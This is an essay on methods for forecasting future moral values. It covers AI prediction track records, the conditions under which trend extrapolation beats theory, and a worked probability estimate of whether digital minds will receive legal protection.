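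Later events have not settled the matter. Hanson guessed that brain emulations would arrive before hand-coded AI, while Yudkowsky expected the reverse. AI arrived before brain emulations, but it was built by training neural networks on huge amounts of data rather than by hand-coding. Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and Yudkowsky gave more than 10%. So far AI has improved over years at several competing companies, which fits Hanson's expectation better.

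Hanson's rule is useful for moral forecasts because most theories about future values also imply something about people alive now. If someone argues that employers will copy only docile workers, we can ask whether employers today promote docile people to their most skilled jobs. But passing a test like this isn't enough, because the reliability of abstract reasoning varies with context in complicated ways, as Hanson says in a later post, *Vet Abstractions*.

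### Kinds of prediction

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sorts predictions by what they claim and how the forecaster reached them. A prediction may give a date or an outcome, describe a scenario, set out a plan, or make a general point about an issue or about other predictions. The forecaster may rely on a causal model, a non-causal model (such as a trend line), the outside view, a philosophical argument, or the judgement of experts or non-experts.

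Forecasters often mix these methods. *AI prediction case study 2* classifies the work of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, as a mixture of the outside view, non-expert judgement and philosophical argument. In the 1960s, Dreyfus noticed that AI projects tended to start with a striking success and then stall. One can accept this pattern as evidence about the projects of his day without accepting his philosophical arguments that computers could never match human intelligence.

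The record of expert judgement about AI is poor. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts contradicted each other. It also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, but *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced this finding to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Many of the experts must still have been wrong, since they contradicted each other, but the study is no longer evidence that their expertise was worthless.

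Experts generally need prompt feedback to develop good judgement, and nobody gets it on forecasts of morality in 2150. A historian's or philosopher's unexplained opinion on the subject therefore deserves little weight. If they set out a causal model, others can at least look for the assumption most likely to fail.

Technology may be easier to extrapolate than morality. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) notes that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular. A forecaster could therefore extrapolate a technology's falling price and use a theory to work out the moral effects. Hal Finney's commenters did something like this when they discussed artificial meat.

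### Tests for choosing a method

How far ahead a trend is worth extending depends on how long its causes are likely to last. Suppose that a trend forecast is typically wrong by 5 percentage points if the driver lasts and by 40 if it doesn't, while a forecast from theory is wrong by 20 in either case. Let $S$ be the chance that the driver lasts until the date of the forecast. The trend has the smaller expected squared error when

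$$25S + 1600(1-S) < 400$$

which requires $S$ to be above about 0.76. If the driver has a 1% chance of failing each year, $S$ stays above this level for about 27 years. If the chance is 5%, it does so for only about five years. A trend can look equally clear in both cases, so the forecaster has to judge the pace of change separately.

To judge whether the driver of a trend will persist, a forecaster has to identify it and then look for something that could remove it. Someone who thinks prosperity has made people more tolerant should ask how a long depression would affect tolerance. Someone who can't identify any driver may still extend the trend for a few years, but has no good reason to extend it for a century.

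Extrapolation also requires a record of the issue's past trend. Preferably, the trend has continued through a recession or a change of government, which is better evidence that it is robust. A trend from another issue can be used only if there is reason to think that both trends have the same cause.

If future agents are no longer human, trends in human opinion are much less informative, and so are many theories. Moral argument theory assumes that people care about harm and fairness, and Ronald Inglehart's theory assumes that insecurity in youth has lasting effects. A theory of selection doesn't depend on human psychology, so it could apply to uploads or to minds unlike any that exist now.

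The last test is whether the theory has support outside the case at hand. If a theory was invented to explain the future of uploads and explains nothing else, it shouldn't replace even a weak trend. The table applies the tests to three questions.

| Test | US acceptance of gay relations in 2030 | Share of meat from slaughtered animals in 2060 | Norms about deleting copies among uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
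| Will the driver persist? | Unclear since the reversal after 2022 | Not if substitutes become cheap | Nobody has observed one |
| Is the horizon short beside the pace of change? | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Has the issue a record? | Yes, a long one | Yes | No |
| Are the agents still human? | Yes | Probably | Only in part |
| Does a theory have support elsewhere? | Partly, from moral argument theory | Yes, from how buyers respond to prices | Partly, from selection |
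| Best method | Trend or no change, with a wide margin | Theory, starting from trends in price | Theory, with low confidence |

These tests can conflict, as when an issue has a long record but a driver that is about to disappear. The driver then matters more, because the record shows only what happened while the driver was operating.

### When both methods fail

For some questions, forecasters have neither a trend to extrapolate nor a well-supported theory to apply. One example is how minds that can merge with each other, if they ever exist, would feel about privacy. A forecaster can still look for a part of the question that is easier to answer, such as how many resources such a mind would need to keep information from part of itself. If secrecy took a lot of resources, that would be some reason to expect less of it, whatever these minds felt.

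The range of moralities among living people also helps show how wide a forecast should be. Danaher cites the philosopher Owen Flanagan, who found that Buddhist communities usually deny or play down the value of the individual self and of righteous anger, while Western liberal communities embrace both. If people who share a biology differ this much, a forecast for minds with a different biology should allow for at least as much variety. Beyond that, the best a forecaster can do is use Danaher's map of possible values and say what evidence would make one outcome more likely than another.

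### Will digital minds have moral standing?

Suppose the question is whether a transformed society will have laws that protect digital minds from harm for their own sake, as many countries' laws now protect animals from cruelty. This is a modest standard, since a society could meet it and still let people own digital minds.

To extrapolate, a forecaster needs past cases of beings who gained standing. Slaves and women gained legal rights, and many countries made cruelty to animals a crime. If this pattern continues, digital minds will probably get at least some protection. But the prediction depends on which cases the forecaster chooses. A forecaster would predict full rights based on abolition, a cruelty law with large exceptions based on farm animals, and no protection at all based on machines. The best-known cases are also ones in which the moral circle widened, but it has also narrowed.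 Many societies once felt strong duties to dead ancestors and sacred groves that industrial societies have mostly dropped.

The causes of earlier moral change may not apply to digital minds either. Slaves rebelled and published accounts of their suffering, and industrial employers came to want free workers. But the makers of digital minds might train them never to complain and to work well without being free.

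An if-then scenario starts with a condition, for example that digital minds own property or can refuse to work. In that case, they will almost certainly have legal protection, because they could bargain for it. It is harder to estimate whether digital minds will get that power.

Analysis starts from incentives and selection. Owners of digital minds will resist protections that cost them much, and will make more copies of the minds that ask for nothing. This theory predicts that powerless digital minds will get protection only where it costs their owners little. Its weakest step is the assumption that owners' interests will decide the law. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833 although many slave owners objected, so the theory fits one of the closest historical cases poorly. However, Parliament paid the owners £20 million in compensation, which suggests that their interests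 still mattered a great deal.

| Method | Inputs | Answer | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Past changes in who counted morally | Probably, at least against cruelty | Choosing which past cases are similar |
| If-then scenario | Whether digital minds can bargain for themselves | Almost certainly, if they can | Estimating the chance that they can |
| Analysis | Owners' incentives, selection among designs | Only where it is cheap, unless they have power | Assuming that owners decide the law |

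Averaging these answers would be a mistake because they don't all answer the same question. Extrapolation and analysis both allow that digital minds could be protected if they have power, and disagree mainly about what happens if digital minds lack it. The if-then scenario can therefore set out the cases, while extrapolation and analysis supply the probabilities.

For illustration, say that digital minds have a 40% chance of gaining the power to bargain, and a 95% chance of protection if they do. If they don't, extrapolation from animal-cruelty laws might give them a 60% chance of protection, and analysis might give them 20%. Averaging often improves forecasts, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* points out, and with equal weights the average here is 40%. The overall chance is then

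$$0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.62$$

The tests give some reason to trust extrapolation less, because its drivers may not apply and the agents are not human. If extrapolation gets a quarter of the weight and analysis gets the rest, the average for powerless digital minds falls to 30% and the total falls to 56%. The total is 74% with extrapolation alone and 50% with analysis alone. These figures are guesses, but protection overall is at least as likely as not under each of these weightings.

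The chance that digital minds gain power affects the total more. With equal weights, raising that chance to 80% increases the total from 62% to 84%, and lowering it to 10% reduces the total to about 46%. A forecaster would therefore learn more by studying who is likely to own and control digital minds than by looking for a better historical analogy.
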